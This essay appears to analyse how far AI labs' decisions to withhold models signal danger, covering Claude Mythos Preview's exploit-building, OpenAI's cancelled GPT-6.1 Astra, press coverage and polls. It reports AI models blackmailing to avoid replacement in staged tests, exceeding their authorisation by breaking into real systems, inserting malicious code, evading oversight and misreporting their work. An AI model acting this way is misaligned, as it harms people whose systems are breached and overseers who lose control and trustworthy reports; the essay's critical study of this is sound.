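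Anthropic withheld the model and the details of nearly all the flaws, but it published a good deal about both. Its system card for the model was 244 pages long and was the first it had issued for a model it wasn't selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. In a technical post, Carlini and colleagues explained several flaws that the software's makers had already fixed. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine that accepted a connection. Anthropic searched OpenBSD about a thousand times, for less than $20,000 in total, and found several dozen other problems.

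The most striking result came when Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. Opus 4.6 had turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, whereas Mythos Preview produced 181. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says this ability was one of the main reasons for the limited release. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares finding a flaw to noticing a weakness in a padlock's design, and building an exploit to making a lockpick that uses it. Much of the argument about Mythos Preview was confused because people treated finding flaws and building exploits as one skill.

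### The charge of marketing

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, listed facts that Anthropic had left out: how often the model reported flaws that weren't real, how it compared with existing security tools, and how much work human reviewers had done. Khlaaf told Mashable in *Is Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing a PR stunt?* (2026) that the vague language raised the question of whether Anthropic was trying to attract investment. Khlaaf also argued that holding back the model kept experts from checking Anthropic's claims, while letting the company present the decision as a public service.

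This charge is serious because the decision that made the model sound impressive also stopped most people from testing it. Tal Kollender, who runs the security company Remedio, called the announcement "brilliant corporate theater" but also thought that automating the search for flaws on this scale was a real danger. DeepLearning.AI's article compared the announcement to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in 2019 and argued that Anthropic had little to lose by waiting as long as its model was ahead of its competitors'.

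The computer scientist Cal Newport argued in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* that the model's ability to find software flaws wasn't new. Anthropic had already said that Opus 4.6 found more than 500 unknown flaws. On CyberGym, a benchmark of known flaws, Opus 4.6 scored 66.6 per cent and Mythos Preview 83.1 per cent, which Newport considered steady progress. He also cited a researcher's complaint that the Firefox attack worked only with some common security features switched off. Newport concluded that people should almost entirely discount AI companies' claims until someone independent verifies them.

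Khlaaf was right about the omissions. Anthropic did report that security contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent of 198 reports. But that figure measures agreement about severity, not the false-positive rate, and the 198 reports were a small part of the thousands Anthropic was claiming.

Newport's argument is weaker. CyberGym asks a model to crash a program using a flaw that the test describes, so it measures little of the exploit-building ability that worried Anthropic. Even on that benchmark, the share of failed tasks halved. His rule also treats all company claims alike, although some are much easier to check than others. For example, Anthropic had given the model to about 50 organisations, including direct competitors, and had promised to publish the details of the flaws within months.

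### Attempts to find the same flaws with smaller models

Some critics tried to show that cheap public models could do the same work. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort tested eight small or inexpensive models on Anthropic's showcase example, a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that gave an attacker full control of a machine. All eight found the flaw. Newport cited this test and a report from the head of Hugging Face as separate confirmations, but a reader pointed out in a comment that the report was about the same test.

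Fort had given the models the one function that contained the flaw and explained where its data came from. In some tests he also hinted at what to look for. He acknowledged that the results were therefore an upper bound on what the models could do alone. Anthropic had narrowed the search too. It had Claude rank each project's files by how likely they were to contain bugs, then asked each copy of Mythos Preview to focus on a different file, starting with the highest-ranked. But each copy still had to find the flaw within its file.

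At a critic's suggestion, Fort also tested six of the models on the repaired function, running each model three times on each version. All six found the flaw in the original code every time, but only one reliably recognised that the repaired code was safe, and three wrongly reported a flaw in it every time. Those three models' success on the original code is therefore poor evidence that they understood it. The OpenBSD flaw was harder, and only one of the eight models worked out the whole chain of errors behind it.

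Fort's second experiment is more convincing. For *System Over Model*, he wrote a simple program that gives a cheap model every file in a codebase, without saying which function to examine. He tried it with six models on the 1,653-line file that contained the FreeBSD flaw. They found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and wrongly reported it in the repaired file in only one of 18. Fort then scanned the core of FreeBSD, about 35,000 files, and got hundreds of possible flaws. He reviewed the 30 or 40 most promising with the help of coding assistants, and the FreeBSD maintainer for the affected code confirmed at least one new bug. All of these tests cost less than $100.

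Fort founded AISLE, a company that sells a competing security system, and he chose instructions suited to this kind of flaw. But he published the program, so anyone can repeat his test. The test shows that finding serious flaws didn't require Mythos Preview, though somebody still had to pick the real ones out of hundreds of candidates.

Neither experiment tested whether the small models could build a working exploit. In the first, Fort asked them how they would fit an attack into the limited space the FreeBSD flaw allowed. None suggested Mythos Preview's solution, which was to deliver the attack in 15 pieces, although some proposed alternatives that Fort didn't test. His work is good evidence against the idea that only Mythos Preview could find such flaws, but much weaker evidence against Anthropic's main reason for holding the model back.

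### Independent tests and confirmed flaws

AISI published its own results about a week after the announcement. Mythos Preview solved 73 per cent of AISI's expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete a year earlier. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. On average it completed 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. But the network had no human defenders, and the model wasn't penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended systems, but said it couldn't tell whether well-defended ones were at risk.

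In May, AISI tested a newer version of Claude Mythos, ARY News reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. This version finished the same attack in six of ten attempts and solved a second simulation, of an industrial control system, in three of ten. Epoch AI explains that Glasswing partners had received this newer version. Some people had compared GPT-5.5 with the earlier version and reasonably found little difference.

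Epoch AI combined the public benchmark results and estimated that the partners' version was about seven months ahead of the trend in cybersecurity, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Most of these benchmarks measure exploit-building, the ability Anthropic was most worried about, so the results support its concern. They also show that GPT-5.5 was considerably worse at building exploits, which weakens a common argument against the hold, that OpenAI had put GPT-5.5 on general sale without causing a catastrophe.

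The evidence on finding flaws is more mixed. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in Firefox 148. Across 21 major organisations, the number of serious flaws reported in May was 262 per cent above the 2025 baseline. But these organisations had also started spending far more on looking for flaws, partly with Anthropic's credits, so Epoch AI couldn't tell how much of the increase was due to a better model.

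The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools when a scan with Mythos Preview reported five flaws. Only one was a real vulnerability, and its severity was low. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better than the earlier tools. Curl is one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, so this result is weak evidence about neglected software, but it suggests that earlier models could already find much of what Mythos Preview could.

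Anthropic answered Khlaaf's question about false positives six weeks after the announcement. In *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), it reported that reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 flaws that the model rated high or critical. They judged 90.6 per cent of them to be real, but only 62.4 per cent to be both real and that severe. In its April announcement, Anthropic was therefore roughly right that the flaws existed but too confident about how serious they were.

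The security researcher Patrick Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked Anthropic's public ledger nearly five months into the project. Among the flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3 per cent. The ledger listed 245 withdrawn flaws and 202 fixed ones, but Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixed. Garrity doubted that the false-positive rate could be as low as Anthropic said. The withdrawals don't prove that it was higher, since Anthropic also withdraws real flaws that somebody else had already reported. But the mismatched totals are a good reason not to rely on any single number from the project.

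### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists have studied how much to believe somebody who knows more than you do and has a reason to mislead you. They call a statement "cheap talk" if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and nobody can check it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that cheap talk can still be informative, but becomes vaguer as the speaker's interests diverge from the listener's.

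Suppose a model's danger can lie anywhere from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and a lab wants the public to think its model is 0.1 more dangerous than it is, because danger suggests capability. If the lab gave exact figures, it would always add 0.1, and the public would learn to subtract it, so the lab would add more. In Crawford and Sobel's analysis, the lab can credibly communicate at most whether the danger is above or below 0.3. The public then estimates 0.65 if the lab says "high" and 0.15 if it says "low". A lab whose model is at exactly 0.3 would like an estimate of 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65, so it has no reason to prefer either word. If the lab wants to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, it always says "high", and the public learns nothing.

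Actions can be more credible than words because they require some sacrifice. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) describes employers who can't observe how able an applicant is. If able people find a degree easier to get, employers can reasonably prefer graduates, even if the degree taught them nothing useful. The degree wouldn't work as a signal if it were equally hard for everyone to get, because less able people would have just as much reason to get one.

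People who defended Anthropic's hold by pointing to the sales it gave up often missed this condition. A dangerous model is probably also a very capable one that customers would pay a lot for, so giving up sales may cost an honest lab more than one that exaggerates the danger. But the honest lab benefits more from waiting in another way, because it avoids the harm its model could do.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A lab with a dangerous model would earn $500 million by releasing it now, but expects to lose $700 million through lawsuits and lost customers after criminals use it. Holding the model back leaves this lab $200 million better off. A lab with a harmless model would earn $100 million and lose nothing, so holding it back costs $100 million. If the publicity from holding a model back is worth $50 million, only the lab with the dangerous model will do it. If the publicity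 is worth $150 million, both labs will, and outsiders can't tell from the decision whether a model is dangerous.

Anthropic didn't publish an estimate of the revenue it gave up. The public waited 63 days for a model of this class, from the announcement until the release of Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. During that time Anthropic could still sell its other models, and the partners were trying a product they might later pay for. The credits probably cost Anthropic less than their face value, because it set the price itself. Holding the model back therefore cost Anthropic money, but perhaps not much for a company of its size.

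### When silence is suspicious

Khlaaf criticized Anthropic for what it had left out, and economists have a well-known argument for treating omissions as bad news. Sanford Grossman made it in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News* (1981). The argument assumes that sellers can prove their product's quality at no cost, and that they can stay silent but can't lie.

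If four labs have models with false alarm rates of 5, 10, 20 and 40 per cent, and none of them publishes its rate, customers will assume that each has the average, about 19 per cent. The best lab therefore publishes its 5 per cent. The average of the other three is now about 23 per cent, so the lab with 10 per cent publishes too. The last two average 30 per cent, which gives the lab with 20 per cent a reason to publish. Only the worst lab is still silent, and everybody can infer that it is silent because its rate is the highest.

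The argument weakens when customers can't check what the labs publish, because the worst lab could then claim 5 per cent. Customers could no longer treat a good number as proof, so a lab that had one would have less reason to publish it, and its silence wouldn't suggest that its number was bad.

Silence can also be innocent when disclosure would do harm, as Robert Verrecchia showed in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983). Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) added that outsiders may not know whether a company has the information at all. Both exceptions applied to Mythos Preview. Publishing the details of unpatched flaws would have helped attackers, so withholding them was no reason for suspicion. And in April reviewers had checked so few of the reports that Anthropic may not have had a reliable false-positive rate, so its silence didn't show that it was hiding a terrible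 one.

The missing comparison with existing tools is harder to excuse. Anthropic could have run other companies' tools on already patched flaws without endangering anybody. It's reasonable to suspect that this would have made Mythos Preview look less exceptional at finding flaws, and the results from curl and from Fort's scanner support this suspicion.

VulnCheck, the company where Garrity works, also noticed in June that Anthropic's showcase FreeBSD flaw was missing from the ledger. Anthropic hadn't disclosed ten other findings that were past its 90-day deadline. A missed deadline is more suspicious than ordinary silence because Anthropic set the deadline itself, although its policy allows up to 45 more days in some cases.

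### How far a hold should change a reader's mind

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a hold should count as evidence of danger. It is the probability that a lab would hold back a dangerous model divided by the probability that it would hold back a harmless one. Here "dangerous" means that the model would help attackers do serious harm that they couldn't do with public tools. The numbers below are all invented.

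Suppose a reader who has heard nothing about a new model's release thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that it is dangerous. Of 1,000 such models, 300 would be dangerous and 700 harmless. If labs hold back 80 per cent of the dangerous models and 20 per cent of the harmless ones, dangerous models are four times as likely to be held back, a ratio of 4. The labs would hold back 240 dangerous models and 140 harmless ones, so a held-back model would have a 240 in 380 chance of being dangerous, or about 63 per cent.

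Now suppose that holds are good publicity, so labs also hold back 60 per cent of their harmless models. The ratio falls to 1.33. Labs hold back 240 dangerous models and 420 harmless ones, so a held-back model has about a 36 per cent chance of being dangerous. The reader learns very little from a hold, even though labs are as careful with dangerous models as before.

The same result follows from odds, which are easier to update when more evidence arrives:

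odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

A 30 per cent probability that a model is dangerous is odds of 3 to 7, or about 0.43. If a lab is 1.33 times as likely to hold back a dangerous model as a safe one, a hold raises the odds to 0.57, or 36 per cent. If an independent evaluator then publishes a result that is ten times as likely for a dangerous model, the odds rise to 5.7, or 85 per cent. In this example the evaluator's result is far more informative than the hold. But multiplying the odds this way works only when each piece of evidence is separate. A lab's announcement, its system card and a news story based on both are mostly one piece of evidence.

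### What raises or lowers the ratio

Holding back a model is stronger evidence of danger if it causes the lab a large loss that a lab with a harmless model would be unwilling to accept. A long delay to a finished product that customers have already ordered is therefore more convincing than a decision not to sell a model the lab never planned to sell. The evidence is weaker when the lab has other reasons for the hold that would apply to harmless models too.

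A lab might limit access to a large model, whatever its risks, because it doesn't have enough chips to serve millions of users. The high price of Mythos Preview suggests that it was expensive to run, so a chip shortage may have contributed to Anthropic's decision to limit access, though the company didn't give this as a reason.

A lab may also hold back a model because the product is unfinished. On 22 May Anthropic said that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough for models of this class, and 18 days later it released Fable 5 with new safeguards. That is what one would expect if missing safeguards were the reason for the hold, but a staged product launch could have followed the same timetable.

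A lab that is about to sell shares or raise money benefits from seeming to be ahead of its competitors, and Khlaaf suspected this of Anthropic. But investors can sue over false statements, so a coming share sale also makes lying riskier. Exaggerating how dangerous a model might become is safer for the company than inventing a test result.

Labs may also want to influence governments. In its April announcement, Anthropic said it was discussing the model's abilities with US officials, and argued that the United States and its allies had to keep their lead in AI. A company that wants stricter rules for powerful models can use a frightening example to argue for them. But this can backfire. In June, an official used the abilities of Mythos to justify restricting Anthropic's models and not its competitors'. Anthropic probably didn't foresee the recall when it announced the hold in April, so the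 recall adds little to the credibility of that decision. Any lab that makes a similar announcement now has to consider that risk.

Holding back a model is stronger evidence of danger when a lab would be penalized for lying about it and others could discover the lie. Partners such as Google and Microsoft could have contradicted Anthropic if Mythos had been ordinary. Their early confidentiality agreements made this harder, though an Anthropic spokeswoman said the partners had requested them, according to Tech Brew's *Anthropic loosens the lid on Mythos*. Some partners also had a financial interest in Anthropic's success. Curl's lead developer and AISI were better placed to contradict the company publicly, and AISI's results largely supported it.

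Anthropic had so much to gain from holding back Mythos Preview that the decision alone justified only a modest increase in concern. AISI's tests and the exploit benchmarks justified a much larger increase. By June there was strong evidence that the model was unusually good at building exploits, weaker evidence that it was unusually good at finding flaws, and little evidence about how it would do against well-defended targets.

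### The "security theater" criticism

Some researchers doubt whether red-teaming deserves much weight. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) applied the term "security theater" to the way companies and governments talk about red-teaming. The term means visible precautions that make people feel safer without making them much safer. The paper examined six exercises, most of them by AI companies, and found no common standard for what testers should look for or report. Only three had led to the publication of specific examples of harmful behaviour. Testers with little time tended to try the same easy attacks, so they might never examine the harder and more serious risks.

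They wrote only that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to theatre, and that red-teaming used this way serves mainly to reassure regulators. They also accepted that companies may use it effectively in private. The six exercises date from 2023 or earlier, and labs have since published much more about some tests.

Spelda and Stritecky (2025) argue in *Security practices in AI development* that good test results can't guarantee a model's safety, because no set of tests can cover everything a general-purpose model might do. They argue that repeated training and red-teaming have nevertheless made companies' safety claims acceptable to the public and to governments, and so have supported commercial development. They are right about guarantees, but tests can reduce a risk without eliminating it. Few people would dismiss car crash tests as theatre because they leave out some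 kinds of crash.

Practitioners reply that good red-teaming is more than a show. Microsoft's red team, in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), acknowledges that scepticism about current methods is healthy, and describes imitating real attacks on whole products. Majumdar and colleagues criticise much current practice but still consider red-teaming a necessary, though small, part of AI security. In the case of Mythos Preview, the search for flaws led software makers to fix hundreds of real ones, which is hard to dismiss as theatre even if Anthropic enjoyed the publicity.

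Feffer and colleagues worried mainly about labs that use red-teaming to reassure people, whereas a lab that holds back a model uses it to warn them. But the warning can also reassure customers, who may assume that if a lab withholds one model because it is dangerous, the models it sells must be safe. That doesn't follow, because a lab can be strict about hacking and careless about a risk its testers never examined.

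## How the press, experts and the public read these announcements

Most people learned about the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra second-hand. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, told the Wall Street Journal that the model fell short in staying within its scope and authorisation and in how it reported its work to users. The Journal published its story on 28 September 2026. Other outlets rewrote it within hours, and some of their versions changed the meaning of what Jain had said.

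### How the wording changed

Readers of two news reports on OpenAI's decision to shelve a model could tell where each claim came from. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, an early Reuters story published by CNA, attributed nearly every claim to The Wall Street Journal and said OpenAI hadn't yet replied to questions. After OpenAI confirmed the decision, The Irish Times ran a version that quoted Jain directly and credited the Journal with the claim that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor.

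The words used for the decision varied, even within a single article. Hale used "pulls", "cancelled", "pause" and "delays", and Mint used "pauses" in the headline and "scrapped" in the first sentence. "Scrapped", "shelved" and "cancelled" roughly fit what OpenAI did, but "delayed" and "pulled" change the meaning. Someone who read in September that OpenAI was delaying its next Astra could easily have mistaken GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, for the delayed model with its faults fixed.

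The Associated Press (2026) wrote that OpenAI was delaying the model "out of security concerns", but Jain had talked about "safety and alignment", which concern whether a model does what people want. Security usually means protection against attackers, so readers might have pictured hackers breaking into ChatGPT. The story mentioned "unauthorized behavior" but left out the other fault, that the model had given a poor account of its work.

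The coverage differed most in its use of "deception", a word that does not appear in Jain's quoted remarks. Reuters attributed the stronger word to the Journal's report, but Rai attributed it to OpenAI, writing of "what OpenAI described as deceptive behaviour". The Free Press Journal's headline put *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* in quotation marks, which makes it look like something OpenAI said. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* said the model "sometimes misled users". Gangwar's (2026) *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* is the furthest from Jain's words, and its page title is "GPT-6.1 Astra canceled by OpenAI after it tried to deceive humans". Nothing in the article describes cheating, unless the word refers to working beyond the assigned task.

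Each of these versions attributes some intention to the model, which may only have left things out. In one passage, Mint instead wrote that the model would be "unable" to tell users accurately what it was doing, which makes the fault sound like a lack of skill. OpenAI hasn't published the transcripts that would settle which description is right. CBS News avoided the problem by quoting Jain and leaving out the word "deception".

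A smaller edit caused a clearer error in LBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of latest model amid safety concerns*. The Irish Times wrote that OpenAI had warned that "Astra, its flagship GPT-6 model" could at times evade human oversight. LBC's article has the same sentence without "its flagship GPT-6 model". The only Astra it names is GPT-6.1 Astra, the cancelled model, so readers would naturally think the warning was about that one. The warning was about GPT-6 Astra, which people could already use, so the omission made it look like another reason to welcome the cancellation.

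### What British experts said

The UK's Science Media Centre, which supplies journalists with comments from scientists, collected reactions on 29 September in *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Fazl Barez of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield and Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, all approved of OpenAI's decision, but none of them thought it was enough.

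Barez called it "great news" that companies were willing to stop a release over failed tests, but wanted independent oversight and a way to find out how a company reaches such a decision. Barez noted that OpenAI had not publicly explained what it meant by scope and authorisation, and offered a definition: being asked to achieve a goal doesn't give a system permission to do anything that might help achieve it. Barez also warned that training a model to do better on the tests where a fault appeared may leave the cause in place, and asked for evidence that any improvement holds in other tests. Ryan Greenblatt had the same worry about GPT-6 Astra's perfect scores, and it applies to OpenAI's plan to reward the right behaviour with more reinforcement learning.

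Baronchelli compared OpenAI to a carmaker that knows its brakes sometimes fail, and found it peculiar that anyone would debate whether to hold back such a product. The comparison works as an argument about duty but less well as a description of what outsiders know, because a carmaker that recalls a car normally has to explain which part fails and what happens when it does. Baronchelli recognised this, adding that the information OpenAI had released "does not tell us how likely this particular model was to cause harm". Barez, asked whether the flaws were a genuine risk to the public, said yes, especially if such a model could reach real people's data and accounts. That answer is compatible with Baronchelli's point, since Barez was describing what could happen, not how likely it was.

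Baronchelli raised another problem that few news stories mentioned. Companies increasingly run AI agents in groups, and Baronchelli's research suggests that testing each agent alone doesn't always predict what a group will do. If so, even a published failure rate for GPT-6.1 Astra would have been an uncertain guide to how a group of its copies would behave.

The three scientists who answered the press office disagreed about slowing down. Barez saw real momentum for a slowdown among the leading developers. Newman-Griffis said that slowing down "isn't the point", complained that the more companies talk about it, the less changes, and wanted governments to set enforceable limits. Baronchelli favoured slowing deployment while research continues, which is close to what OpenAI did with this model. Three replies don't show what the whole field thinks, but they were more careful than most of the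 headlines.

### Suspicions about motives

Politicians and commentators on both sides of US politics looked for other reasons for the decision or doubted that it meant much. On the left, Democratic Senator Chris Van Hollen welcomed the cancellation but wrote that without mandatory standards "we're just trusting the AI giants to do the right thing". He had earlier asked OpenAI to reconsider releasing GPT-6 Astra and was still waiting for answers, according to a post reproduced by lamplighter (2026) in *OpenAI Scraps Rollout of New Model over Safety Concerns*, on the forum Drudge Retort. Mother Jones, a left-leaning magazine, discussed the cancellation alongside OpenAI's history of working with the Trump administration to expand AI development and the agreements that OpenAI and many other technology companies have with the Defense Department.

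Smith (2026), in *OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch* for the conservative site RedState, connected the decision with President Trump's plans to put America's AI race "center stage". Trump and the Speaker of the House were due to meet the heads of several AI companies the next day. CBS News reported that David Sacks, who had advised Trump on AI, urged caution but said the warnings about AI were "becoming a panic" and thought the companies should manage safety risks themselves. Trump called the idea that AI could endanger humanity a "hoax". A commenter under lamplighter's post called a halt to AI a "Dem scam" and suspected that the two biggest companies wanted less competition.

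Political party was a poor guide to what people wanted, though. Florida's Republican attorney general, James Uthmeier, was asking a court to stop OpenAI from developing new products without safety standards approved by a third party, a demand close to Van Hollen's.

The theories about motives don't explain the cancellation well. A company that wanted to please an administration which dismissed such fears had no obvious reason to announce that its newest model had failed safety tests, especially the day before its president met Trump. A more ordinary explanation for the timing is that OpenAI's developer conference was also the next day, and developers would have expected to hear about a model due in October. The suspicion about competition is more plausible for the companies' calls for an industry-wide slowdown, since rules that are expensive to follow can protect the companies that are already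 ahead, whereas cancelling a model on its own gave OpenAI's competitors a chance to gain ground.

People who dismiss warnings about AI can have commercial motives too. Jensen Huang, who called warnings of human extinction "doomsday narratives", is chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that a slowdown would leave unsold. Axios described OpenAI's pause in August as a contest in which OpenAI "blinks first", which makes caution look like weakness, but it also noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. These motives don't tell us whether GPT-6.1 Astra failed its tests, because a company can have a selfish reason to announce a true result.

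### Recurring misreadings

In May 2025 Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 described a staged test that was taken for a real incident. The model worked as an assistant at an invented company, and the testers gave it emails showing that the company would soon replace it with another AI system and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. They also told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model often threatened to reveal the affair, and did so in 84 per cent of runs even when the emails suggested that the new system shared its values.

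The engineer and the affair in Anthropic's test were fictional, and Anthropic had designed the scenario so that the model could only try blackmail or accept its replacement. When testers gave it more options, it preferred ethical ones, such as pleading with managers by email. TechCrunch's headline was that the model "turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline". The article explained the set-up, but someone who read only the headline would think that a model had threatened Anthropic's staff when they tried to switch it off.

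The staged setting is also not a good reason to dismiss the result. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues, working with Anthropic, gave Claude Opus 4 a similar scenario. The model chose blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it stated that it was in a test. These figures do not support the idea that the model was only playing along with an obvious test, although its written reasoning may not reflect what it would do at a real company, and the scenario was contrived in either case.

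**Mistaking an ability for an intention.** In June 2026 Sacks said on a podcast that Amodei had come to Washington in April "and basically said that he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos", according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). Anthropic publicly described Mythos as a general-purpose model that was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. People build weapons to attack, but Mozilla used Mythos Preview to repair Firefox. Sacks was right that the ability could do great damage, and he acknowledged that he meant the model's "advanced cyber capabilities". But the word "weapon" could lead a listener to conclude that Anthropic had set out to make one, or that the model wanted to attack something.

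The word "autonomous" can cause the same confusion. In OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold, it means that a model, once given a goal, can carry out an attack without a person guiding each step. In everyday English, it can also mean that the model picks its own targets. Readers can't tell from a headline about "autonomous cyberattack risks" which of these the lab found. The difference matters because limiting who can use a model helps much more against the first than the second.

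**Readers can take a hold as proof of danger.** In its 7 August announcement about GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said that it could not rule out a Critical level of ability. It had paused only the work that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists the announcement in its database of AI incidents and hazards as *OpenAI Pauses Astra AI Model Over Autonomous Cyberattack Risks* (2026). According to the entry's AI-generated summary, however, OpenAI had "paused development" after assessments "revealed" that the model might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks.

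The summary turned out to be roughly right about the model, which OpenAI rated Critical in early September, but the evidence on 7 August didn't yet justify that conclusion. The database may have good reasons to record hazards that haven't harmed anyone. But because a lab gets an entry when it tests a model and announces a precaution, anyone who compares companies by their number of entries could rank a careful lab below one that runs no tests.

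A release shows that the lab judged the remaining risk acceptable, and that judgement can be wrong, as OpenAI's was with the GPT-4o update of 2025. Readers can mistake a release for proof of safety, and Jain's remark about an "extremely high bar" for models that OpenAI ships makes that mistake easy. Digital Trends' article on the cancellation ended with its writer preferring to wait "for an AI that's honest about its work". That preference is sensible, but it assumes that OpenAI would release only models that had reached that standard. OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra even though it was worse than GPT-6 Astra at mentioning obstacles.

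**Readers can mistake candid reporting for a sign of a worse product.** The blackmail headlines were about Claude because Anthropic had tested its own model and published the result. A month later, Lynch and colleagues reported tests of 16 models from several companies. In one version of the blackmail scenario, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash both blackmailed in 96 per cent of runs, so a customer who had switched from Claude to Gemini because of the headlines would have gained nothing on this measure. The rate was 80 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79 per cent for DeepSeek-R1.

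### When alarm was justified

Some readers were alarmed by these announcements, with good reason, because AI agents were breaking into real computer systems during the same months. Digital Trends reports that hundreds of OpenAI's internal agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. According to Engadget, OpenAI's agents also entered other systems, including Australia's Medicare system, a German coding forum, and a community-run service that distributes Ruby software. OpenAI also found more than 50 cases in which agents had posted images from ChatGPT users on photo-sharing websites.

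These incidents varied in seriousness. At the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, OpenAI's models reached information that was already public, according to CBS News. In Australia they accessed non-public data and added files to a government server, Mother Jones reported, and OpenAI apologised. That incident happened in June but became public only in late September. Other companies had similar trouble. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of the 19 unsanctioned actions that AISI recorded during its own tests. They included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project.

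OpenAI's monitoring was also slower than one might hope. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to be offline reached a public chatbot. The monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes, according to Mint, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the training run.

OpenAI said that GPT-6.1 Astra was not the model in that incident, and nobody has connected it with the others. Several articles nevertheless listed the incidents directly below the news of the cancellation, and Mint wrote that tests of GPT-6 Astra "supported" the concerns about its successor. The incidents show that agents sometimes exceed their authorisation outside simulations and that their owners may not notice for weeks, so there was reason to worry about a model with more of this tendency, but they aren't evidence of how GPT-6.1 Astra behaved. An accurate account of an agent's actions is also much more valuable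 when the agent might have accessed somebody else's computer.

### What surveys show about trust

Americans had little confidence in AI companies' handling of risk even before OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters and Ipsos surveyed 1,277 US adults online over four days ending on 20 September 2026. *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, in The Straits Times, reports that 73 per cent worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. When asked to choose, 73 per cent said it was more important for the United States to develop AI safely and responsibly, while 23 per cent said it was more important to stay ahead of other countries. Fifty-five per cent thought slowing down AI development was a good thing, and 13 per cent thought it was a bad thing. Most respondents wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards.

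The poll also gives a rough idea of how widely the companies' warnings had spread, since 69 per cent of respondents had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. It is less useful for showing a trend. The share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent, but chance alone could produce a difference of nearly four points if the August sample was about the same size and both were simple random samples.

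CBS News and YouGov interviewed 2,051 US adults on 16 to 18 September, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that people tended not to expect AI companies to manage the technology responsibly on their own, and wanted companies and the government to share responsibility. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use models to harm others. Respondents seem to have distinguished between models acting harmfully on their own and people misusing them, which many news stories don't do. Their views were not closely tied to age or party.

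Three in five Britons told YouGov that they weren't fans of the big AI companies, according to *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026). In the United States, a vast majority favoured making AI companies meet independent safety benchmarks, according to *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (Claims Journal, 2026).

An earlier poll suggests why people might distrust a safety announcement. In May 2026, CBS News (2026) and YouGov asked 2,064 US adults why AI companies were encouraging people to use AI. Large majorities thought the companies wanted more power for themselves and wanted to replace human workers. Smaller majorities also thought they wanted to advance science and medicine and make everyday tasks easier. People with these views could see a cancelled release as a sincere precaution or as another bid for influence.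 Two-thirds of respondents also doubted that government policies would ensure appropriate use of AI.

### How disclosing a failure affects trust

The polls measured general attitudes, not whether people find a lab more trustworthy after it admits that a model failed a test. Low trust in companies is compatible with either answer, because a suspicious reader might think "at least they admitted it" or "I knew it".

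The closest experiments are about other kinds of disclosure. For *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran 13 experiments on trust in people, such as teachers and designers, who had used AI in their work. Participants had less trust in those who disclosed it than in those who kept quiet, and the least trust in those whose AI use someone else revealed.

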